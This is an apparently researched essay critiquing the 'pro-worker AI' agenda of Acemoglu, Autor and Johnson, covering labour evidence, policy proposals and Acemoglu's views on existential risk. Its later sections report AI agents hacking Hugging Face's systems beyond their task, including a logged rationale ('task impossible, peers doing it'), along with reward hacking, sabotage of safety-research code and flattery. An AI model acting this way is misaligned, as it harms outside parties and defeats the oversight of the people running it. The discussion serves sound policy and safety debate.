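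The evidence for the speech tool is better. Food-delivery workers in China often have to phone customers to get into a locked building or find a flat, which is difficult for those with hearing loss. In 2024 developers at one delivery platform added a chatbot to the app that turns the worker's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Chen and others compared workers with hearing loss with other workers who had similar experience on the platform. Before the tool, the workers with hearing loss completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews, although they typically worked longer hours and stayed longer on the platform. The tool closed the gap in reviews, and these workers then performed better than their hearing colleagues, in line with their greater experience.

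The three economists report the direction of these changes but not their size. Orders and reviews also differ from hourly pay, though workers who complete more orders probably earn more.

This tool looks more like expertise-levelling than new task creation by the economists' own table. Most delivery workers could already phone a customer, and the tool let more of them do it. If people order the same number of meals, some of the extra deliveries would otherwise have gone to other workers. Acemoglu and colleagues still count the tool as pro-worker because it makes these workers' other skills more valuable. Most people would agree that it is good for workers, which suggests that the strict test of having no losers is too demanding to guide policy.

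Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, has a tool similar to the AMT Assistant. Its engineers used to read sensor data from customers' factories, write maintenance reports and have them translated. The AI now drafts and translates the reports, which has reportedly halved the time they take. It also helps electricians find faults. Acemoglu and colleagues expect the tool to increase demand for both engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages. The measured benefit so far is time saved on existing work, while the new and harder assignments are mainly a hope.

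### Gans's objection to the definition

Joshua Gans wrote that he did not know what pro-worker AI was and, after reading the February 2026 paper, was not sure anyone did. He pointed out that expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. A tool that expands what workers can do makes expertise less scarce, so it is hard for that tool to also make expertise more valuable.

Gans's best example is education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling removed most of that advantage. By the paper's reasoning, schooling is an expertise-levelling technology with mixed effects on workers, but Gans thinks its authors, all of them teachers, would readily call it good for workers.

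Both halves of the definition can hold at once, because expertise can become more common and more valuable if demand for it grows faster than supply. For example, American statisticians did not recognise data science as an occupation until 2018, and by 2024 it employed 246,000 people at median pay of $113,000. But Gans is right that whether a tool meets the definition depends on how markets respond, which nobody can tell from the tool alone. An official deciding whether the AMT Assistant deserved a subsidy would need to predict airlines' demand for repairs.

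A more useful test might be whether a tool raises the total pay of everyone who does or could do the work, and whether those who lose out can move to other work. Schooling and the speech tool would both count as pro-worker under this test. Using it would also mean accepting that a policy can be good for workers overall and bad for some of them, which Acemoglu and colleagues already accept when they discuss individual tools.

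### Do people and AI work well together?

The three economists argue that AI is better suited to helping experts than to replacing them. A machine that works alone has to be right almost every time, but a stethoscope helps a doctor even though it cannot diagnose anyone.

Unlike a stethoscope, AI can give bad advice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mostly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to help when the person alone was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. This is an awkward result for the critics, because AI will outperform people at more tasks as it improves.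 However, the experiments mostly used older systems, few of which were designed for collaboration. Acemoglu and colleagues cite this study and conclude that governments should fund research on better designs.

They also offer evidence that automation need not keep reducing labour's share. Rich countries have automated far more than poor ones, yet in 2020 labour received 60.5 per cent of GDP in Northern America and 43.4 per cent in Northern Africa. They attribute the higher share in rich countries mainly to new tasks. The comparison is rough, since many people in poor countries work for themselves and statisticians have to guess how much of their income counts as pay.

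History is also a less certain guide if AI can learn a new task as quickly as people can. Fibre-optic networks created work for electricians because no machine could install them. If a future system could take over such work as soon as it appeared, inventing new tasks would do little for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AGI is distant, and that even those who disagree should build for several possible futures, many of them without AGI.

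### Can a government steer technology?

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, builds on Gans's objection. AEI doubts that governments can steer technology at all, because its effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses. For example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service, even though the machines were expected to eliminate tellers. AEI also makes an argument associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that officials lack the local knowledge to choose winning technologies. It would rather governments spend money on training and safety nets and keep markets competitive.

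The number of bank tellers held up for decades after cash machines arrived, then fell a great deal once customers began banking on their phones. That history is a good reason to be wary of confident forecasts, including optimistic ones. AEI calls technology's effects on jobs unpredictable, yet it also predicts that wages will eventually rise if AI proves to be a powerful general-purpose technology.

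Governments have changed the direction of technology before. In a 2016 study of the car industry, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that higher fuel prices, including taxes, led companies to develop more clean technology and less dirty technology. Steering AI by its effect on workers would be considerably harder, because there is no way to measure how much a piece of software adds to human expertise as directly as a fuel tax measures fuel.

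At the paper's February launch, described in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Johnson disputed the view that nobody can or should change technology's direction. Acemoglu agreed that government could not change it alone and said researchers in the industry needed different priorities. Autor spoke of steering AI "modestly". The three therefore claim less than AEI suggests.

Gans and AEI both ask which market failure the policies would correct. With pollution, economists could point to harm that companies did not pay for. Acemoglu and colleagues name several failures, including tax distortions, worker rents and path dependence, but they are unsure how much damage these do. In the version of their paper for the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, they write that the failures "lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI". In the abstract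 of the working-paper version, they write more cautiously that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

### The Economist's attack

On 17 August 2026, The Economist published *The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing*. According to Mindel's *Extraordinary Machine* (2026), the article mainly targeted Acemoglu's work on institutions and AI. It quoted an unnamed economist's complaint that Acemoglu uses his models "to inform populist policies that have been tried before and failed", and it questioned the colonial mortality data behind a famous 2001 paper. *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the article also criticised his 2024 forecast of AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu conceded that the forecast had missed AI agents.

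Acemoglu said on X that the Economist article felt like a "hit piece", and the magazine then printed a letter from him. *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* (Yıldız, 2026) reports that he wrote that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, its criticism, not his work, was unconvincing. A Project Syndicate commentary, reprinted in the Dhaka Courier, pointed out that an article about Acemoglu's scholarship ended with his influence on AI policy. It accused the magazine of trying to weaken the case for pro-worker AI by belittling its best-known advocate.

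Doubts about settlers' death rates in the colonial era have almost no bearing on policy questions such as whether Medicare should pay for AI that helps nurses. The criticism of the forecast matters more, because a government that expects small gains from automation would give up less by discouraging it. The charge about failed policies is hard to assess without knowing which policies the unnamed economist meant. Jacobin reports that the magazine also called Acemoglu's approach unspecific, a fair complaint about several of the nine proposals.

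The economics blogger Noah Smith, whom the article quoted, thought its criticisms were usually justified but did not discredit Acemoglu as a researcher. In a 2026 paper with Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, Acemoglu found that income per working-age adult grew faster in places with lower birth rates, apparently because a shortage of young workers encouraged labour-saving technology. Smith asked how automation could make up for an ageing population if it also pushes down wages without raising productivity much.

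Acemoglu had answered a similar question from Cowen on Conversations with Tyler in July, saying that automation is sometimes a response to scarce workers, "in which case it's really very important for enabling economic growth". The theory of so-so automation supports this point, since a machine saves more money where labour is scarce and expensive. But the point complicates the policies, because a measure that discourages automation in general will also discourage it where workers are scarce.

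### Taxes on labour and software

According to the Project Syndicate commentary, the nine policy directions in the February 2026 paper include antitrust enforcement and protection for workers' expertise, neither of which was in the group's 2023 programme.

Tax reform addresses the clearest market failure, which is that labour is taxed more heavily than equipment and software. Acemoglu and colleagues would bring the tax on hiring and training a worker into line with the tax on buying a machine. This answers part of Gans's objection and much of AEI's, because officials would not have to judge individual tools.

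Pro-worker AI is also software, so a tax on software makes it more expensive. The reform favours tools that keep people involved only because they use more labour. Suppose an airline could maintain some of its aircraft with the Automator, for $120,000 in software and $80,000 in pay, or with the AMT Assistant, for $40,000 in software and $165,000 in pay. The Automator is cheaper, at $200,000 against $205,000. If the government cuts taxes so that labour costs the airline 10 per cent less, the Automator costs $192,000 and the Assistant $188,500, and the airline switches. But if the Automator's software cost $90,000, the airline would still choose the Automator after the tax cut. Taxes change decisions when the options cost about the same, so they would mainly prevent so-so automation.

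Sweden, which roughly halved the payroll tax for young workers between 2007 and 2009, provides some evidence on the labour side. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found in 2019 that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, while young workers' take-home pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older workers. Firms with many young employees also grew and bought more equipment. Cheaper labour therefore created jobs, but the study does not show that firms chose a different kind of technology.

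American payroll taxes pay for Social Security and much of Medicare, so a large cut to these taxes would require other funding for those programs. Congress moved in the opposite direction in 2025 by making the generous tax treatment of equipment permanent.

### Health care and education

Developers build what they expect customers to buy, and in health care and education the customer is often the government. The United States spent $4.9 trillion on health in 2023, and government insurance programmes paid 43 per cent of it. Governments also provide about 92 per cent of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that governments set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and buy tools that meet those goals. The federal government could also change what Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays for care from nurse practitioners who use AI. Officials would need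 to understand the technology to do any of this, so Acemoglu and colleagues also propose building AI expertise in government, including a federal unit to advise other agencies.

Public money can spread a technology. A 2009 law gave hospitals incentives to adopt electronic health records and penalties if they did not, and in less than a decade the share with such records rose from about 10 per cent to nearly all. The records are a less encouraging example of pro-worker technology, because many doctors came to resent them. In a 2016 study of American doctors, Christine Sinsky and colleagues found that for every hour doctors spent with patients, they spent nearly two on records and desk work.

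A trial in education was more promising. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested Tutor CoPilot, an AI that suggests what tutors might say next, with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was nine points for pupils of the lower-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 a year per tutor. This is strong evidence that AI can improve people's work at little cost, although the tool mostly brought weaker tutors closer to the level of stronger ones, and a school might respond by hiring less experienced tutors.

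Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are helping to develop a tool for teachers that would use short quizzes and classroom observations to suggest how to group pupils and what to teach each group. They plan to evaluate it first in a large Indian state, and hope to do the same in Kenya and Nigeria. They think schools might eventually hire more teachers to work with the small groups. Gans likes the idea but notes their uncertainty, since the tool could also let less skilled people teach.

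Recent American government purchasing has given mixed support to pro-worker AI. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments and receive a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician has to confirm each refusal, but the payment rewards savings rather than better care. Medicare also announced a ten-year programme, to begin in July 2026, that pays providers when patients' chronic conditions improve. A clinic could earn that money by giving nurses better tools or by relying on software and employing few nurses. In July 2025 the federal government told schools that they could spend grants on AI and that teachers should lead its use.

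The government's record on in-house expertise is also mixed. In March 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who helped agencies build and buy software. In December it announced a new corps of about 1,000 technologists who would serve two years.

### Worker voice

Workers bear many of the consequences of the AI that managers choose to install, so Acemoglu and colleagues want workers to have formal ways to influence these choices, partly through unions. They also suggest updating health and safety rules to limit intrusive surveillance and untested AI that could put workers at risk. In July, Acemoglu told Cowen that Japanese, South Korean and some German carmakers had redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they brought in robots, but that American companies had not.

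*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared German companies that had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards with slightly younger companies that did not. It found that firms with this form of worker voice invested more in equipment and outsourced less. Wages did not rise, and the share of income going to capital increased. Putting workers on boards evidently does not deter investment, contrary to opponents' fears. But a minority of seats did not raise labour's share of income, so raising it probably requires giving workers stronger powers, such as the right to bargain over technology.

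Some American unions have used that right. In February 2025, dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment. In July, after a strike of nearly a year, video-game performers won a contract that requires studios to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. The American Federation of Teachers took a more cooperative approach. That same month, it announced a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. The academy gives the union a chance to shape how teachers use AI, but the companies funding it want to sell AI to schools.

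The dockworkers' contract shows a limit of relying on worker voice to bring about pro-worker AI. The contract may well preserve good jobs, but it does not create new expertise. Unions exist to protect their members, and blocking a machine is often easier than getting a company to invent a better one.

Legislators have been more willing to restrict particular practices than to give workers a say. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An EU directive on app-based work also requires that a person, not an algorithm, decide to dismiss someone, and member countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people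 and required them to tell workers about such systems. Newsom objected that the notification rules covered even harmless tools.

American politicians now disagree over whether states may pass such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

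### Who owns what a worker knows

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms now record their employees' skilled work and train AI on it, in effect getting employees to train their own replacements. Writers, artists and translators face the same problem when AI companies collect their published work. Companies get valuable expertise without paying a market price for it, and the people who produced it get little or nothing. If people expect this, they have less reason to learn difficult skills. The three economists want legal rights that give people more control over how others use their expertise.

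Copyright could help authors to a limited extent. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train AI on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement did not establish that authors have a right to payment when AI is trained on their books.

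Employees are in a weaker position. In the United States an employer usually owns the copyright in what its staff produce at work, and copyright doesn't cover skills, so a call-centre agent who is good at calming angry customers has no legal claim to that ability. Performers have won the most protection. A California law in force since January 2025 voids a contract term that lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the term doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer.

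An individual right to refuse to be recorded would do little for most employees, because the company could record a colleague instead. The performers' contract works partly because a union negotiated it for all of them. Protecting expertise may therefore depend more on worker voice than on property law.

Stronger rights also have drawbacks. If AI companies had to pay for all their training data, the largest could afford it most easily, which would work against the group's aim of more competition. AI that learns from the best workers can also teach new ones, so a law that let experts withhold their knowledge would protect their pay partly by keeping novices less capable.

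### Research, competition and licences

Companies may do too little research on designing AI that works well with people, because competitors can copy the results. Acemoglu and colleagues propose federal grants to fund more of it. The government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which they think is enough to make a difference. That sum could not match what companies spend on the most advanced models, but studies of how nurses or electricians use AI are far cheaper.

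A related proposal would award money through competitions like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In 2004 DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best entry covered just over seven. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. The contest succeeded, but it helped create an industry that may put drivers out of work. A prize for pro-worker AI would have to reward an effect on workers, which takes longer to judge than a race. The economists also doubt that as many publicly funded failures would be politically acceptable in the United States as in China.

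Antitrust enforcement is meant to weaken the dominance of the leading AI firms, which start-ups hope will buy them. Stricter merger review might leave more room for companies with a different business model. American courts were reluctant to break up technology companies in 2025. One federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some data with rivals. Another rejected the government's case against Meta's ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp.

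The ninth proposal is to loosen occupational licensing, the rules about who may do which work. A nurse practitioner with good AI might safely do some of the work that only doctors may do now, but doctors' organisations have long opposed such changes. The policy addresses a real failure, since licences often raise prices without clearly improving quality. But Gans remarked that a doctor would not think it pro-worker, and it fits badly with the strict definition of the term because it deliberately exposes one group of workers to competition from another.

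Licences do sometimes protect patients. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where some patients saw a nurse practitioner and others a doctor. The nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 per cent longer and were 20 per cent more likely to need an avoidable hospital admission within 30 days. Good AI might close that gap, but a government would want to test that in a trial before changing the law.

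States have begun to rewrite these rules, though not in the way the economists had in mind. In August 2025 Illinois protected existing experts by banning AI therapy while letting licensed therapists use AI, mainly for support work. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews some prescriptions without involving a doctor each time. Neither state gave nurses or other less senior staff a larger role.

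## How the critique treats existential risk

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson designed their nine policy directions for a world in which people still control the machines, and few of the nine would help if people lost that control. They justify this focus with the sixth premise, that control by an elite is a greater danger than superintelligence. Acemoglu has made most of the argument for this premise, usually in short newspaper articles, and his position has changed a good deal over time.

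### Acemoglu's position from 2021 to 2026

In a July 2021 Washington Post article, *The AI we should fear is already here*, Acemoglu (2021) told readers to be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He listed lost jobs, surveillance, the use of algorithms in American bail and sentencing decisions, and damage to democratic debate. He wrote that AI had progressed almost entirely on narrow tasks and did nothing close to true reasoning. He ended by advising people to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

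By August 2024 he was arguing more carefully. In *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), which the Oman Observer reprinted, he still thought it highly unlikely that the industry was on a path to AGI. But he added that even if it was, the most immediate danger would come from people misusing weaker systems. Someone who expects superintelligence could accept this claim about which danger comes first.

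In *Will We Squander the AI Opportunity?* (February 2025), Acemoglu called AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", as MIT News records. He said the risk was "not only (or even mainly)" that superintelligent machines would rule over people. He was more concerned that AI would undermine people's ability to learn, experiment, share what they know and find meaning in what they do. He later developed part of this worry into his model of knowledge collapse.

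The critique's treatment of existential risk changed most in September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside systems. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, Acemoglu (2026) blamed the way companies train their models. Five years earlier, he had told people to stop worrying about superintelligent rogue AI. He now called preventing it a "more urgent challenge" than the broader one of aligning AI with society's interests, though he wrote that both matter. Social Europe reprinted the article as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026).

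He also wrote that he saw no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. This offers limited reassurance, because in the rest of the article he accuses the companies of training the models badly.

He still thinks it matters most whose objectives AI serves, and he still considers AGI the wrong goal. In the July 2026 essay that 虎嗅 translated, he wrote that both the excitement about AI and the extreme fear of it were misplaced and misled people about how to develop it. *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), published in Nature the following month, likewise urged developers to build tools that amplify human expertise instead of racing to replace people.

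### A pause, a ban and a warning

The statements the three economists have signed offer another clue to what they think, although people sign such things for many reasons.

In March 2023, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but it is unclear whether any of the three economists did.

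*Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) went further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this would be done "safely and controllably". The Guardian reported that Acemoglu was among the Nobel laureates who signed it; it is uncertain whether Johnson or Autor did. Acemoglu's signature suggests that he does not regard superintelligence purely as a distraction. But he could have signed largely for the reasons in his own work, since the statement's list of concerns begins with economic obsolescence and disempowerment and mentions extinction last.

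All three signed *We Must Act Now*, a warning about AI's economic effects, in July 2026. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reported that the centre's co-directors, who include Autor, had signed. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that more than 200 economists joined them, including 16 Nobel laureates. The statement warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentioned large-scale job losses but not extinction or loss of control, so signing it doesn't indicate what they think of premise 6.

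In a post quoted on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, Acemoglu explained why he signed the statement. He had felt unable to sign the first version and had helped to revise it. He agreed most with the closing call to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans". Smith declined to sign because the statement named no policies and because he thinks nobody can predict whether an invention will replace workers or help them. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution says in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) that he is glad no policymaker tried to steer the steam engine. Both men were attacking the fifth premise. Smith went further than the statement on security, writing that AI presents a very severe threat and that people must act on it.

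Johnson and Autor have said much less than Acemoglu about superintelligence. Johnson's warnings mostly appear in work with Acemoglu, such as their 2023 New York Times essay *Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse*, which is about a few companies controlling information. On the podcast *Possible* in 2025, Autor said the bad future he thought more likely resembled the film *Mad Max: Fury Road*, in which most people fight over scraps. He feared that people's skills would lose their value, not that nobody could control the machines. Premise 6 is therefore mainly Acemoglu's, and he has defended it with at least five arguments.

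### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered the Washington Post article the same month in the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He objected that Acemoglu had moved from "AI is dangerous now" to "stop worrying about superintelligence" without giving any argument about superintelligence. He pointed out that climate change already contributes to wildfires, and nobody concludes from this that it can't cause famines in 2100.

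Alexander also questioned the evidence that AI was already causing harm. Acemoglu had cited his own research with Autor, Restrepo and Jonathon Hazell, which found that firms cut hiring by about 1 per cent when they increased their use of AI by 1 per cent. It found no discernible relationship between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Acemoglu called damage to jobs perhaps the "most ominous" effect of AI, but in 2021 that damage was itself largely a forecast.

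Alexander's reply is logically decisive, but a better version of the distraction argument holds that people have limited attention and that stories about extinction use it up. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them.

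Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read. If stories about extinction distract people from present problems, a sample of that size should have shown some sign of it.

The experiments tested only some of what "distraction" might mean. Participants read a few headlines, which is different from years of news coverage. They also did not have to choose between issues, as a legislative committee with limited time or a foundation with limited money must. Lawmakers can still address both present harms and catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act regulates software that screens job applicants and also requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale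 harm.

Campaigners also combine the two. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence and calls for shared prosperity, legal liability for AI companies and an end to AI monopolies. In the organisers' own poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe and 72 per cent wanted companies to be legally responsible for harm, so at least four in ten must have wanted both. The organisers may, however, have chosen questions that favoured their position.

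### Are people mistaking machines for persons?

In the 2024 article, Acemoglu complained that safety researchers treat AI systems as if they had personalities. Anyone who does so may conclude that the solution is to give the system good values, as Anthropic tries to do with its constitution. He thought it more important to ask who controls the technology, what they want and which rules bind them. His example was the man who drove a car into a crowd at the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017, an attack that no amount of car safety research would have prevented.

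He is right that good values in a model are not enough, since whoever owns the model can train another version without them. But the car is a poor comparison for an AI agent, because the driver chose where the car went, while an agent chooses many of its own steps, including some that nobody may have wanted. Alexander had already made this point in 2021, writing that people misusing technology was "as old as dirt" but that "technology misusing itself" was new.

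That worry does not require a machine to have feelings or a personality. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, while crashing into other boats and catching fire. It still scored 20 per cent higher than human players on average. The program was not a person, but it effectively pursued a goal its makers had not intended.

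By 2026 Acemoglu was himself describing AI systems that cheat and take unauthorised actions to reach their goals. That view is hard to reconcile with his objection about persons in its original form, but his question about who controls the systems still applies.

### Does fear of AI feed the hype?

Acemoglu also suspects that talk of superintelligence is good for business because it attracts talented staff and investors and makes the public think AGI is imminent. It also gives executives who grew up on science fiction what he calls "another free pass".

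This argument has some merit. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They may have been sincere, but they were also telling investors that their products would be immensely powerful.

A speaker's motive can't settle whether a warning is true, though. If a drug company boasted that its new painkiller was dangerously strong, doctors would still need to know the safe dose. Many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, both of whom Acemoglu named in 2021. A campaign to ban superintelligence also seems unlikely to attract money to the companies trying to build it. The sensible response to hype is to discount sellers' promises and warnings alike, and to rely more on tests by outsiders.

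### Is AGI too distant to matter?

This argument has held up worst of all Acemoglu's arguments. In 2021 he wrote that AI was "not even that good" at facial recognition, language comprehension or problem-solving. He has since dropped that view and praised AI's mathematical proofs, and Lichtenberg reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption. He still doubts that AI is close to being reliable and general enough to take over whole jobs, and he told Lichtenberg in August 2026 that the models needed "a lot of detailed babysitting".

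In his July essay, he draws a lesson from speech recognition. In 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking could already transcribe speech with 95 per cent accuracy. But consumers gained almost nothing from it for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, compatibility problems and a poor match with what customers wanted.

This is a good reason to expect slow productivity gains, but it gives little reason to expect dangers to develop slowly. Millions of firms have to reorganise their work around AI before it can raise national output, while one system or one user may be enough to do great harm. A dangerous AI doesn't have to be general either. A system that could break into almost any computer network would be very dangerous even if it couldn't repair a roof or comfort a patient. Attacking computers is also an easy task to learn in Acemoglu's sense, because an attack has a clear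 measure of success, and AI improves fastest at tasks of that kind.

A long wait for superintelligence would not by itself make the danger unimportant. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within 20 years and a 5 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. The combined chance is 0.5 per cent, or 40 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Someone who puts the combined chance at one in a million gets 8,000 expected deaths and can reasonably turn to other problems. To defend premise 6 this way, Acemoglu would need to argue for a probability near the lower figure, and he has never published one.

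### Is misuse by people the greater danger?

Acemoglu's best argument is a thought experiment from 2024. Let T be the date when someone builds AGI, perhaps 2040, or the date when AI systems start acting on their own, if that comes first. One year before T, AI is already extremely capable, and a group of people, Corporation X, still controls it. If Corporation X wanted to destroy democracy and enslave people, it could, so the threat that others expect from AGI would have arrived before AGI did.

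Corporation X might do similar damage without meaning to. Acemoglu suggests that democracy may stop working properly once inequality passes some threshold, and a company enriching its shareholders would not stop at that threshold. Guardrails inside the model would not help, because the company could use its technology however it liked. A rival, Corporation Y, might not help either, since competition could make both more ruthless. He concludes that even perfectly aligned AI would not make people safe without much stronger institutions to restrain companies and governments.

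That conclusion is correct, and anyone who works only on alignment should take it seriously. But it establishes only that misuse could come sooner, not that it is the greater danger. Excellent institutions would not make people safe either if nobody could get the machines to follow instructions, because a democratic government with a misaligned AI would be in as much trouble as Corporation X.

The thought experiment also depends on a clean break at T, with people in full control the day before. Events in 2026 suggest a gradual change instead. Agents that were nowhere near superintelligent did things that nobody had authorised, while the companies that made them still controlled most of their behaviour. If people lose control gradually, misuse and misalignment will be problems at the same time, as when a company rushes out an agent it can't fully control, and it may be hard to tell them apart.

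### Distorted intelligence

Acemoglu's newest argument concerns the kind of system the companies are building. They improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well on measures such as users' approval, time spent with the product, the share of simple tasks completed and scores on standard tests. All of these measures are imperfect substitutes for what people want.

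Suppose a customer service model earns one point for each complaint it closes. Solving a complaint takes ten minutes and closing it with a polite but useless reply takes one, so useless replies earn ten times as many points an hour. Unless the company can tell the difference, training will favour them. Acemoglu thinks this is how companies end up with models that cheat on tests, hide what they have done, give wrong answers confidently and flatter their users. He notes that social media companies also chased a few narrow measures, with less capable technology.

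He also suspects a problem with using the same model for coding, law and advanced mathematics. Companies adjust the weights of the whole model each time they train it for one of these, so it may learn to do well on each measure in a way that distorts how it behaves elsewhere. He calls the result distorted intelligence and describes it as a "brittle house of cards" that will malfunction more often as people demand more of it. He admits that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

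Two experiments from 2025, neither of which Acemoglu cites, make the suspicion more plausible. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. It began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. The other misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, so better training may prevent some distortion, as Acemoglu hopes.

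Acemoglu's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents made an unauthorised attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. He quotes a log, published by METR, in which one agent noted that this was outside the intended scope of its task, then gave its reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". Anthropic attributed security breaches by its own agents to recklessness and the narrow pursuit of a task.

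In *Forvrengt intelligens på KI-fronten* (2026), Agenda Magasin's Norwegian translation of the article, Acemoglu compares the AI in the incident to a supercar with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work, which people shouldn't drive until both are fixed. He contrasts this with the usual view, in which the car has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel because it is better than the driver.

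The log fits his account of agents that pursue a score too hard. It fits the house of cards comparison less well, because a brittle system ought to fail at difficult work, and these agents succeeded at a difficult task they should not have attempted.

Gans made a related objection in his exchange with Acemoglu, writing that such cases are not super *versus* distorted intelligence but "super AND distorted intelligence", the traditional concern of AI safety research. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose capability is dangerous because its goal is absurdly narrow. The AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and it becomes so capable that it turns everything within reach into them, including people.

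Part of the dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Acemoglu had already argued, in the question that opened the exchange, that plants and insects also pursue goals, and that real intelligence is general, holistic and usually well adapted to its environment. By that definition the paperclip machine is not very intelligent. But it would still be far more capable than people at whatever it needed to do, and the definition would not make it less dangerous to them. Acemoglu's account of how AI goes wrong is plausible, but it describes misalignment, so it is hard to use as a reason to worry less about superintelligence.

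It does lead him to a different remedy. He proposes that companies use simpler measures that are harder to cheat on, and confine models to clearly defined domains such as legal work. More realistically, he says, they could build applications that use only some of a general model's abilities. A model that can only search case law and draft contracts has few ways to attack anybody. But some narrow domains are dangerous in themselves, such as computer security, where the agents of July 2026 did their damage.

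Gans called this remedy "walls on use" and disliked it. He argued that such a rule would have prevented most of what people now do with AI and given start-ups no chance, though he acknowledged a bias because he has a start-up that makes AI teaching assistants. The rule would leave experiments to a few approved organisations, which is the kind of top-down control that Acemoglu himself deplores when governments apply it to people. Gans would rather deal with harm after it happens, and he is optimistic because people have learned to live with one another's distortions. That comparison is a little too comforting, because a reckless employee is one person who needs sleep and fears prison, while a company may be running thousands of copies of a reckless agent.

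### How fast to adopt a technology that might be disastrous

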